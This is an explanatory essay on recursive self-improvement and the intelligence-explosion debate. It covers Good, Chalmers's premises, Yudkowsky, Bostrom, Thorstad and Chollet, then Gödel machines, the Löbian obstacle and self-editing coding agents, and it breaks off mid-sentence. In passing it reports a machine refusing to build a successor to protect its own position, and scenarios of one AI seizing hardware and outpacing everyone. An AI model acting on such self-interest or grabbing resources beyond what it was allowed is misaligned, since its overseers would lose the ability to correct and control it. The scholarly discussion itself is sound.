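# Self-improving machines and the prospect of intelligence far beyond the human level

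## The idea of a machine that improves its own intelligence

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. Human engineers may take part in every round or in none. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile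 enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Later writers have disputed the word "unquestionably". The phrase "intelligence explosion" is still used, and usually means a period in which AI's contribution to AI research makes its capability rise faster and faster.

Good also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine declined to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. So from early on, the idea had two versions, one in which a machine alters itself and one in which it builds a successor. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts both as recursive self-improvement. He also includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

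### Why machines look easier to improve than brains

Brains improve too, but slowly and within narrow bounds. A person can learn, and evolution can change the species over many generations, but nobody can double the number of neurons in a person's brain to test whether that person thinks better. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) suggests that people are not much cleverer because neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and the head may be about as large as it can be without making the body top-heavy. A computer faces neither limit, because its builders can make it as large as a warehouse.

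Speed was another advantage. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) guessed that within ten years electronic parts might work perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. Faster parts alone do not make a machine think faster than a brain, because the brain runs an enormous number of slow parts at once. Good concluded in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well. Faster hardware guarantees only that the same program gives the same answers sooner. Larger hardware can run more copies of the program side by side. Good expected machines to gain from that too, because they could exchange information directly, while a human committee depends on what he called "the slow medium of speech".

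A machine's most important advantage for self-improvement is that its mind is a set of files. An engineer can copy the files exactly, alter the copy, run both versions on the same problems, and keep whichever does better. If the change does harm, the original is still there, as it would not be after surgery on a brain. A copied AI system also starts with everything the original had learned, whereas each new human engineer has to spend two decades learning what the last one knew. People can also direct the search for improvements, because they can control artificial selection intelligently, whereas natural evolution is, as Good put it, "extremely wasteful and blind".

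Engineers today can read every number in a large neural network and still not know what most of those numbers contribute to its behaviour, so a machine that could read its own numbers would not necessarily understand them. Testing a new training method also takes time and computing power, because somebody has to train a network with it to find out whether it works.

### What "rewiring" can refer to

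Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

An early example is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed in the late 1950s. It contained simple units that each received signals through exciting and inhibiting connections. In the version Good described, a unit with *x* active exciting connections and *y* active inhibiting ones gave the output (*x* − *y*)*v*, where *v* was a number the experimenter could raise when the machine responded well. Modern networks work on a related principle at a much larger scale. Each connection has an adjustable number called its **weight**, and a large network stores what it has learned in many billions of weights.

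**Training** sets the network's weights. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Developers usually then freeze the weights, so they do not change as people use the network.

The **architecture** is the network's design, which determines what computations it performs and how its parts connect. Designers choose it before training begins. The **scaffold** is an ordinary program around the finished network that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold might let the network search the web, or run code it has written, read the error messages and try again.

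All of this takes **compute**, the amount of calculation used to train a model, run it or test research ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of the research and development compute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024, while final training runs used only about 10%.

An AI "rewiring itself" can mean several things. Changing its weights is most like learning in a brain, where existing connections grow stronger or weaker. Changing its architecture is more like giving a brain a new anatomy, and usually requires at least some retraining because the old weights were fitted to the old design. The result is then closer to a successor than to an altered version of the same machine. A system that edits its scaffold leaves its network unchanged, though it may well solve problems it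 failed at before. Improving the training method also leaves the existing network unchanged and benefits only networks trained afterwards.

These routes take very different amounts of time and money. A program can rewrite a scaffold and test the result quickly, while training a new frontier model is slow and expensive. A report that an AI system has "improved itself" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part changed.

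### Doing more with the same compute

Better training methods and architectures raise **algorithmic efficiency**, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a model of a certain quality took 100 units of compute to train last year and takes 50 this year, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

They measure algorithmic progress by how long it takes to train a network that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. By their account, better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages to a factor of about 2.5 a year, or a doubling of efficiency roughly every nine months.

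The number uses training time as a stand-in for compute, which is fair only if the hardware stays the same. GPT-2 is also very small by present standards, and the authors note that a fuller account would look at what models can do with their knowledge and whether improvements that work at small scale work equally well at large scale. The published estimates they collect range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of building a model. All of these rates are fast, but compounded over seven years, the lowest and highest differ by a factor of more than half a million.

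Efficiency also differs from intelligence. A developer who halves the cost of a given capability may spend the saving on a more capable model or on running twice as many copies of the current one. Ord makes this point against much recent modelling, which tracks efficiency because nobody has a good scale for intelligence. He argues that, strictly speaking, such models describe an efficiency explosion or a "labour explosion", a rapid growth in the amount of AI work available. He still regards them as a rough lower bound, since a system that can raise its efficiency could presumably also do research to raise its intelligence.

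### History of the idea

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, predicted before Good did that machines would overtake humans. In a 1951 talk, he said he expected this to happen soon after machines began to think.

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) addressed the objection that a machine cannot do more than its designer can, because it does only what it was built to do. Medieval engineers, he wrote, must often have said that no machine could put out more work than a man put in, yet one stoker now keeps a whole factory running because the coal he shovels releases far more energy than he uses. Ashby thought that intelligence could be amplified in the same way, because solving a problem comes down to selecting the right answer from the possible ones, and a person can select something that then does most of the selecting.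 In his example, a man decides which of two plumbers to ring, a choice of one bit, and his secretary then picks that plumber's number out of a directory of 50,000, a choice of 15.6 bits.

Ashby then calculated that, since engines gave a workman about ten thousand times the power of his muscles, an intelligence amplifier of the same ratio would give him an IQ of a million. This figure means little, because IQ ranks people against each other and has no sensible multiples. But Ashby was right that a machine can surpass its designer. Chess programs, for example, beat their programmers. He did not have the idea that such a machine could go on to improve its own intelligence.

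Good described the loop of machines designing better machines some years before the famous passage. In the 1959 lecture he wrote that a good enough machine, costing say $100 million, "can be put to work designing an even better machine". In 1962 he proposed educating an artificial Newton, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many superb ones. That now looks wrong, because AI systems have become useful for writing software and running experiments while still falling short of human researchers in important ways. Most of the evidence about self-improvement comes from this long intermediate period.

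The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff put the loop into equations in 1985, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, later brought it to a wider public. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he compared the change with "the rise of human life on Earth". Vinge's deadline of 2023 passed, as Good's had, without the predicted event. This is a reason to distrust their estimates of timing, but it is less relevant to whether the loop would work once a capable enough machine existed.

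In 2001 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a system that might start out well below human ability but would be able to understand and modify its own design. The idea was attractive because programmers would have to build only the seed. Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising, and plausibly coining, the term "recursive self-improvement". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote the standard book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which has become the common usage, and he distinguished several forms it could take.

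In a second tradition, which shares some of this vocabulary, "intelligence amplification" has often meant enhancing human thought, with the person still at the centre. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a report on Ashby's work, was already close to this meaning when it described his machines as amplifying human intelligence the way a bulldozer's engine amplifies the driver's muscles. Good expected people and machines working in close partnership to do the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine arrived. Vinge's list of routes to superhuman intelligence included biological improvement of the human intellect and computer interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent. An enhanced human could in principle work on further enhancements, so a self-improvement loop is possible here too, but it would depend on improving brains, which are hard to copy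 and test.

### Three separate claims

Good's passage moves in two sentences from a machine that designs machines to an intelligence far beyond the human. At least three claims lie along that path, and each could be true while the next is false:

- AI helps to improve AI.
- This help makes progress in AI accelerate.
- The process ends in systems that far exceed human intelligence.

Writers easily conflate different ideas about machines that improve their own intelligence. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) examined the claim that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. This combines a claim about how fast AI will improve with a claim about how capable it will become. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers often confuse feedback loops, full automation of research and acceleration,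 and call any of them "recursive self-improvement".

The least controversial of the three claims is that AI helps to improve AI. Ord lists examples going back a decade, including the use of AI to find better ways to train neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of those networks' computing time. But many technologies help to improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design computers, and nobody takes that alone as proof of an intelligence explosion.

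Whether the help speeds up progress depends on how the gains change from round to round. Suppose an AI system scores 100 on some scale of ability and helps build a successor that scores 110. The successor's help then adds 5 points, the next system's adds 2.5, and so on. Every system in the series is better than the last and contributes to the next, yet none reaches 120. If each round instead adds 10 points and takes the same time, progress is steady. It speeds up only if the gains grow or the rounds get shorter.

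Even if a speed-up were observed, its cause would be unclear, because AI companies have also been rapidly hiring staff and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies are growing two to three times a year, and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3 times a year. They therefore ask about **self-sustaining acceleration**, meaning growth in AI capability that keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a stronger case, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; the model must stop matching reality before it reaches infinity.

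AI progress could accelerate without taking AI far past the human level. Growth that starts explosively can flatten out, as population growth does when food runs short, and its initial speed does not determine where it flattens. The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check whether a change has worked, while its ability at most other valuable tasks lags behind.

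Conversely, AI could far exceed human intelligence without any acceleration, if ordinary progress continued for long enough and met no ceiling. Good considered such a ceiling in 1962 and thought it "odds on" that there was none. He added that if he was wrong, the main hope for explosive progress in science would lie with specially bred men and women, though the ceiling might last only until these geniuses began working on it.

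## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to it

The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's argument as a series of premises, which makes it easier to see where a critic could object. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

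1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will come. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which he considered cautious. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

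### The first two premises

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, ought to manage it much faster. Some philosophers reject the first argument. John Searle, for instance, held that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

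The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot improve the process to get a more intelligent child. Simulating a brain may have the same problem, since a more faithful copy of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks safer than it did in 2010, when nobody knew which method would succeed. A critic would have to hold that humans are already near a peak of possible intelligence, or that people's ability to build intelligence happens to stop at the human level, and Chalmers found neither very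 plausible.

### The proportionality thesis

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which rests on Good's loop. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its human designers by some margin, and each machine designs another that exceeds it by at least the same margin, the series eventually reaches AI++. This assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the **proportionality thesis**.

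The table below shows how much depends on how the gain changes from round to round. The human designers score 100, and each machine designs the next. In the first column, each machine is 10% better than its designer. In the second, the gain halves every round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which is Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail. In the third, the gain shrinks more slowly, as 10% divided by the number of the round.

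| Round | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 121.4 | 145 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 156 |

The first series passes a hundred times the human score on the 49th round. The second never reaches 122. The third also has diminishing returns but no ceiling, though it would take more than 600 rounds to double the human score. So a critic has to show how quickly returns diminish, not only that they do.

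The numbers also depend on the scale. If we replace the scores in the first column with their logarithms, the same machines improve by a smaller percentage each time. Chalmers saw this problem and answered that the scale must roughly match ordinary judgements of intelligence, but nobody has such a scale for machines. On that kind of scale, something that scored 100 times the human level, for example, would deserve to be called superintelligent.

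The table also does not show how long a round takes. In a second argument, which goes back to Solomonoff's 1985 paper, machines get faster instead of cleverer. Suppose a machine takes two years to design one that runs twice as fast. The next design takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so an infinite number of rounds fits into four years. Chalmers expected physical limits to stop this well before infinity. He pointed out that either kind of explosion could happen without the other, and that a large gain in speed would partly compensate if gains in intelligence diminished.

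Chalmers had little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observed that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing helped to produce the computer while the average person produced nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this comparison comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that it confuses intelligence with skill at design. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers can reply that the thesis has to hold only for one kind of machine, over enough rounds of improvement to reach superintelligence. But if each round adds 10% and the target is 100 times the human score, that still takes 49 rounds, and one example from the 1930s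 and 1940s is weak evidence that the thesis would hold in the 30th round.

Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and thought opponents would do best to attack the proportionality thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to a symposium of 26 contributions on his article, he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on that thesis.

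He thought that if the process stopped, it would most likely be because somebody chose to stop it. People may decide not to build AI+, or governments may forbid it. The machines might also be unwilling to build successors, because their designers made them that way or because they concluded that successors would not be in their interests, as in the story that Good discussed. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create a better one could be enough to restart the process, but if it was not the first, other AI+ systems might be able to hold it back.

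### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky, who had described the "seed AI" in 2001, tried to strengthen the argument by treating it as a problem in economics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what return an AI gets when it invests its thinking in improving its own thinking, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea of an intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. It would level off if *k* was below 1 and keep growing if *k* was above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled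 every tenth of a second. The speed of an explosion therefore depends on how long each generation takes as well as on how much it adds. The reactor is not evidence about AI, and Yudkowsky said that he did not mean it as evidence.

Yudkowsky then described three possible worlds. If *k* is well below 1, better AI does little to improve AI further, and the result is a "fizzle". If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. If *k* is far above 1 and the generations are short, a single AI rewrites its software, acquires more hardware and soon surpasses everyone else. He thought the third was the most likely, mainly because of the evidence from human evolution.

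Natural selection is slow and clumsy. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and people get far more than four times as much done with them. Yudkowsky concluded that building better minds did not get steeply harder on the way up to the human level, and he knew of no reason why it should do so just above that level. Selection also acted on brains from outside, with roughly constant pressure. An AI that improved its own design, as humans have never been able to do, would get better at doing so as it became cleverer, so its progress should accelerate.

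This is better evidence than the example of Turing, because it covers millions of years. But it comes from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky admitted that it was hard to quantify. He also thought that selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger over time, which would hide some of the increase in difficulty. People can also only look back on a history in which intelligence did evolve, since planets where it got stuck have nobody to notice. And even if the difficulty rose slowly for natural selection, it might rise faster for engineers, who work with different materials and methods.

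Yudkowsky predicted from this picture that a self-improving AI without outside help would either get stuck or start to grow rapidly, with perhaps only a narrow range in between. AI systems have since spent years in that range, but they have had outside help throughout, so the prediction has not failed. However, it gives little guidance about the mixed teams of people and machines that now do the research.

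### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) split the question into two parts. In Thorstad's account, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to **optimization power** divided by **recalcitrance**. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

Suppose a system does the design work itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the effort. If recalcitrance doubles too, the two cancel out and intelligence rises at a steady pace. If recalcitrance stays the same, the pace doubles, which gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance halves, the pace quadruples, and if this pattern continues, the system reaches infinite intelligence in a finite time, which is 18 months with Bostrom's numbers.

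The formula does not determine which case is real. Bostrom suggested several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. For example, developers might find quick improvements to the first simulated brain, feed a system the contents of a large library, or discover one missing idea that made everything else work. Thorstad accepts that some of these could happen, but he sees no reason why they would keep recalcitrance low while intelligence rose many times over. Access to the Library of Congress, for instance, has not made people superintelligent.

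Bostrom also gave an example in which effort stays roughly constant while a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, a rate he said was roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. But chip companies and laboratories were spending far more on research each decade during that past progress. If their effort had been constant, progress would have been getting easier. Thorstad's main objection starts from this growth in spending.

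### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The research effort needed to keep up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because good ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

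Yudkowsky had already drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the history of chips. Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, but the computing power of its chips had grown faster. Thorstad's own example supports this. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. If research effort had risen as fast as transistor counts, it would have far outgrown the fall in productivity, and progress would have sped up. So progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, provided that research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Whether AI research meets that condition depends on its returns, which researchers have tried to estimate.

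The weakness in this reply, as Thorstad emphasises, is that a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

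Whether progress in chess looks linear also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chess programs have also improved along with computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700. Yudkowsky noted that a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 while running on about a fifth as much computing power. Chess ratings still don't measure research ability, which is what matters here.

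More computing power can also run more AI researchers. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, prompted an online argument about how much this would help. The co-author imagined a company that could duplicate a talented engineer called Ava. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and specialise, whereas a company that kept hiring ordinary engineers would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A commenter replied that a company full of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots. A laboratory could test this by giving the same research problem to ten copies of one system and to ten different systems, then comparing the results.

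Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he asks for evidence as strong as the claim. Davidson and his co-author also defend a weaker claim, which they argue would be nearly as worrying for AI safety if true. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly holds that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly bring changes that matter for safety. One could consistently agree with Thorstad about the strong claim and with his critics about the weak one.

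### Bottlenecks

Even a brilliant researcher may have to wait for an experiment to finish. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building factories, mining materials and generating electricity also take time, and an AI cannot make them thousands of times faster overnight.

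The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of research into a year. The share of the work that is hard to speed up may also shrink, because a clever researcher looks for ways around whatever is slowest. Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent agent, unlike the uranium in the reactor, may try to push out the rod that is slowing it down. He expected an AI to start by improving its code, which needs no new factories, rather than wait years for better chips. That works only if better code can be found and tested with the chips already available. People can measure how long shortages of compute or other delays can hold up the loop, at least for the research they do now.

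### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a different kind of objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In the summary quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that a better brain alone would achieve little because the environment is what currently limits human intelligence. In a passage quoted by the website Mind Matters (2018), he added that the human brain has built-in assumptions about having hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. According to Mind Matters, he expected intelligence to keep growing, but only at a linear pace, like other scientific achievements.

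Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its holders shape their environment. Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. A chimpanzee brought up in a human family shares much of the same environment but does not learn algebra, so brains can be a limit too. Chollet is right that a person who grew up alone would not invent algebra either, but modern AI systems learn from an enormous amount of what people have written. It is still unclear how much more a better thinker could do with the same books, instruments and data, and the answer may be different for mathematics and for biology.

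Yudkowsky more or less agrees that past progress has been linear. In his 2013 paper he suspected that exponentially growing investment in science had produced a roughly constant amount of progress each year in many fields. He blamed this partly on the way large groups of people work, and stressed that all those scientists had the same kind of brain. Their record therefore cannot show what would happen if the brains improved as well.

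Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. One reply, in the online discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, was that the theorem matters only if all data are equally likely. The real world has patterns, and an AI would need to outperform humans only on problems found there, so Chollet's objection fails on logic alone.

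His denial that there is any general intelligence is harder to dismiss. Chalmers had addressed a similar objection by showing that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence". It requires an ability, which might be programming, that lets systems with more of it build systems with still more. It also requires that a second ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with the first. This answers the logical point, but someone still has to show that the two abilities do rise together. Chalmers thought a link to scientific ability more likely than a link to happiness. If the two abilities do not rise together, the result may be the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues described.

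### One machine or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in late 2008, accepts that machines could speed up progress enormously but doubts that one machine would do it by itself. In Yudkowsky's summary of his position, which Hanson had not confirmed as fair, progress comes from the combined work of billions of people, each contributing at most a tiny part. An AI as able as a human would be one more contributor. As AI got cheaper, it would do a growing share of the work, and growth would speed up across the economy.

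Growth could still be very fast. In Hanson's models, the world economy doubles in between a month and a year, compared with roughly two decades at recent growth rates. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the gains would be spread across many firms or concentrated in one project.

Yudkowsky replied that the economic record comes from people who could not redesign themselves, so it may not apply to machines that can. He also thought that adding people to a problem is a poor way to add intelligence. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a large crowd who voted on every move over the internet. But the crowd had to agree on one move at a time, while thousands of laboratories can follow different ideas at once and copy whatever works. A project that bought its chips and borrowed its methods from others might well improve faster than one that relied on itself. Measuring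 how much of a leading project's improvement comes from its own AI, and how long rivals take to catch up, would help settle the matter.

### Measuring the disputed quantities

Nobody in these debates has found a fault in the logic of Chalmers's third step. If every machine in a long enough series improves on the last by the required amount, superintelligence follows. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether that condition holds. Researchers can measure much of this by looking at how much more research a better AI system gets done, how fast the remaining ideas become harder to find, and which parts of the work do not speed up.

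But measurements from one or two rounds cannot show what happens on the fortieth. Yudkowsky warned against picking a favourite past trend and assuming that AI will follow it, since growth in computing, science and evolution has taken many different shapes. He wanted models of what caused those shapes. Thorstad uses population growth to show how misleading a trend can be. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by the end of the century.

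## Programs that rewrite their own code

A program is text, so a program that can edit text can edit itself. The difficulty is knowing which edits to keep. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs turned out to be impractical, and recent systems try each edit on test problems instead.

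### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber named his design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) starts with an ordinary problem solver, which could be any existing learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms, statements taken as given, that describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what increases or reduces reward, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms also describe the machine's entire starting code, including the searcher.

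The searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove, for each one, that making it now would bring more expected reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime than leaving the code as it is. As soon as the searcher finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, the searcher keeps running and might find something better. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 10% faster but delete the searcher. The machine can make that change only if it proves that doing so is worth more than waiting for later discoveries. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite globally optimal, meaning that the machine never makes a small improvement that prevents a larger one.

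Requiring a proof makes a change safe only by the machine's own standard. If the reward function favors the wrong thing, the machine could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The axioms must also include assumptions about how likely different environments are. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that these assumptions are arbitrary, so a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

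Finding the proofs is harder still. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some good rewrites even with unlimited time. With limited time it would miss many more, because the time needed to check every possible proof in order of length grows exponentially with that length. Schmidhuber's searcher saves time by running short programs that write proofs, but this helps only when a proof has a pattern that a short program can produce.

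A rewrite that gives the same answers in fewer steps might have a manageable proof that it is an improvement. Most useful changes to an AI system are harder to prove beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of equipping a program that writes code with a tool for running tests. The tool might help, or it might confuse the neural network that uses it, depending on how the network was trained. Nobody has axioms from which a machine could deduce which would happen.

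Schmidhuber did not worry about unprovable improvements, because he thought that humans could not do much about them either. But engineers improve software all the time by trying changes and measuring the results, without proving that the changes will help.

### Trusting a successor

Machines that rely on proof also face a difficulty when they build successors. Suppose machine A designs machine B, which uses the same axioms and rules but is better at finding proofs. B acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. Before switching B on, A tries to prove that B will be safe. It cannot check B's actions one by one, because B is meant to find actions that A has not found. So A needs a general principle that any action the rules prove safe really is safe.

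Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem as follows: if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T also proves X. Here T is the shared system of axioms and rules, and X is the statement "this action is safe". If A could prove the general principle for every action, T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, so the proofs would be worthless.

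A machine can prove that its successor's reasoning is sound if the successor uses a weaker set of axioms, but each generation would then have less reasoning power than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013 and found partial ways around it. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions reasoning with probabilities as another partial solution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor is more intelligent than its maker and must still be trustworthy.

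The obstacle prevents a machine from fully certifying, by its own rules, a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. The machine may still be able to build a better successor without that certification. Human engineers have no such certification for the things they build or for their own reasoning.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models made it practical to test edits instead of proving beforehand that they would help, because the models can suggest edits that have a reasonable chance of working. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver used a language model to generate better versions and returned the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each version by the average quality of the solutions it produced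 on other tasks.

With GPT-4, performance rose over the first few rounds on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits. One of the resulting improvers also beat the original on five other problems. It scored 75.1% on one type of logic puzzle, compared with 21.2% for the original, but only 22.1%, compared with 20.6%, on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

With the weaker model GPT-3.5, the same procedure made the improver worse on average. Only 3 of the 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often had sensible ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. A self-improvement loop can therefore make a program better or worse, depending on the model it uses. Zelikman and colleagues did not call their system full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself never changed.

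### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine proves nothing. It breeds coding agents, which are language models with scaffolds that let them carry out programming tasks by themselves. The first agent was a simple Python scaffold around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then ran for 80 rounds, adding one agent per round:

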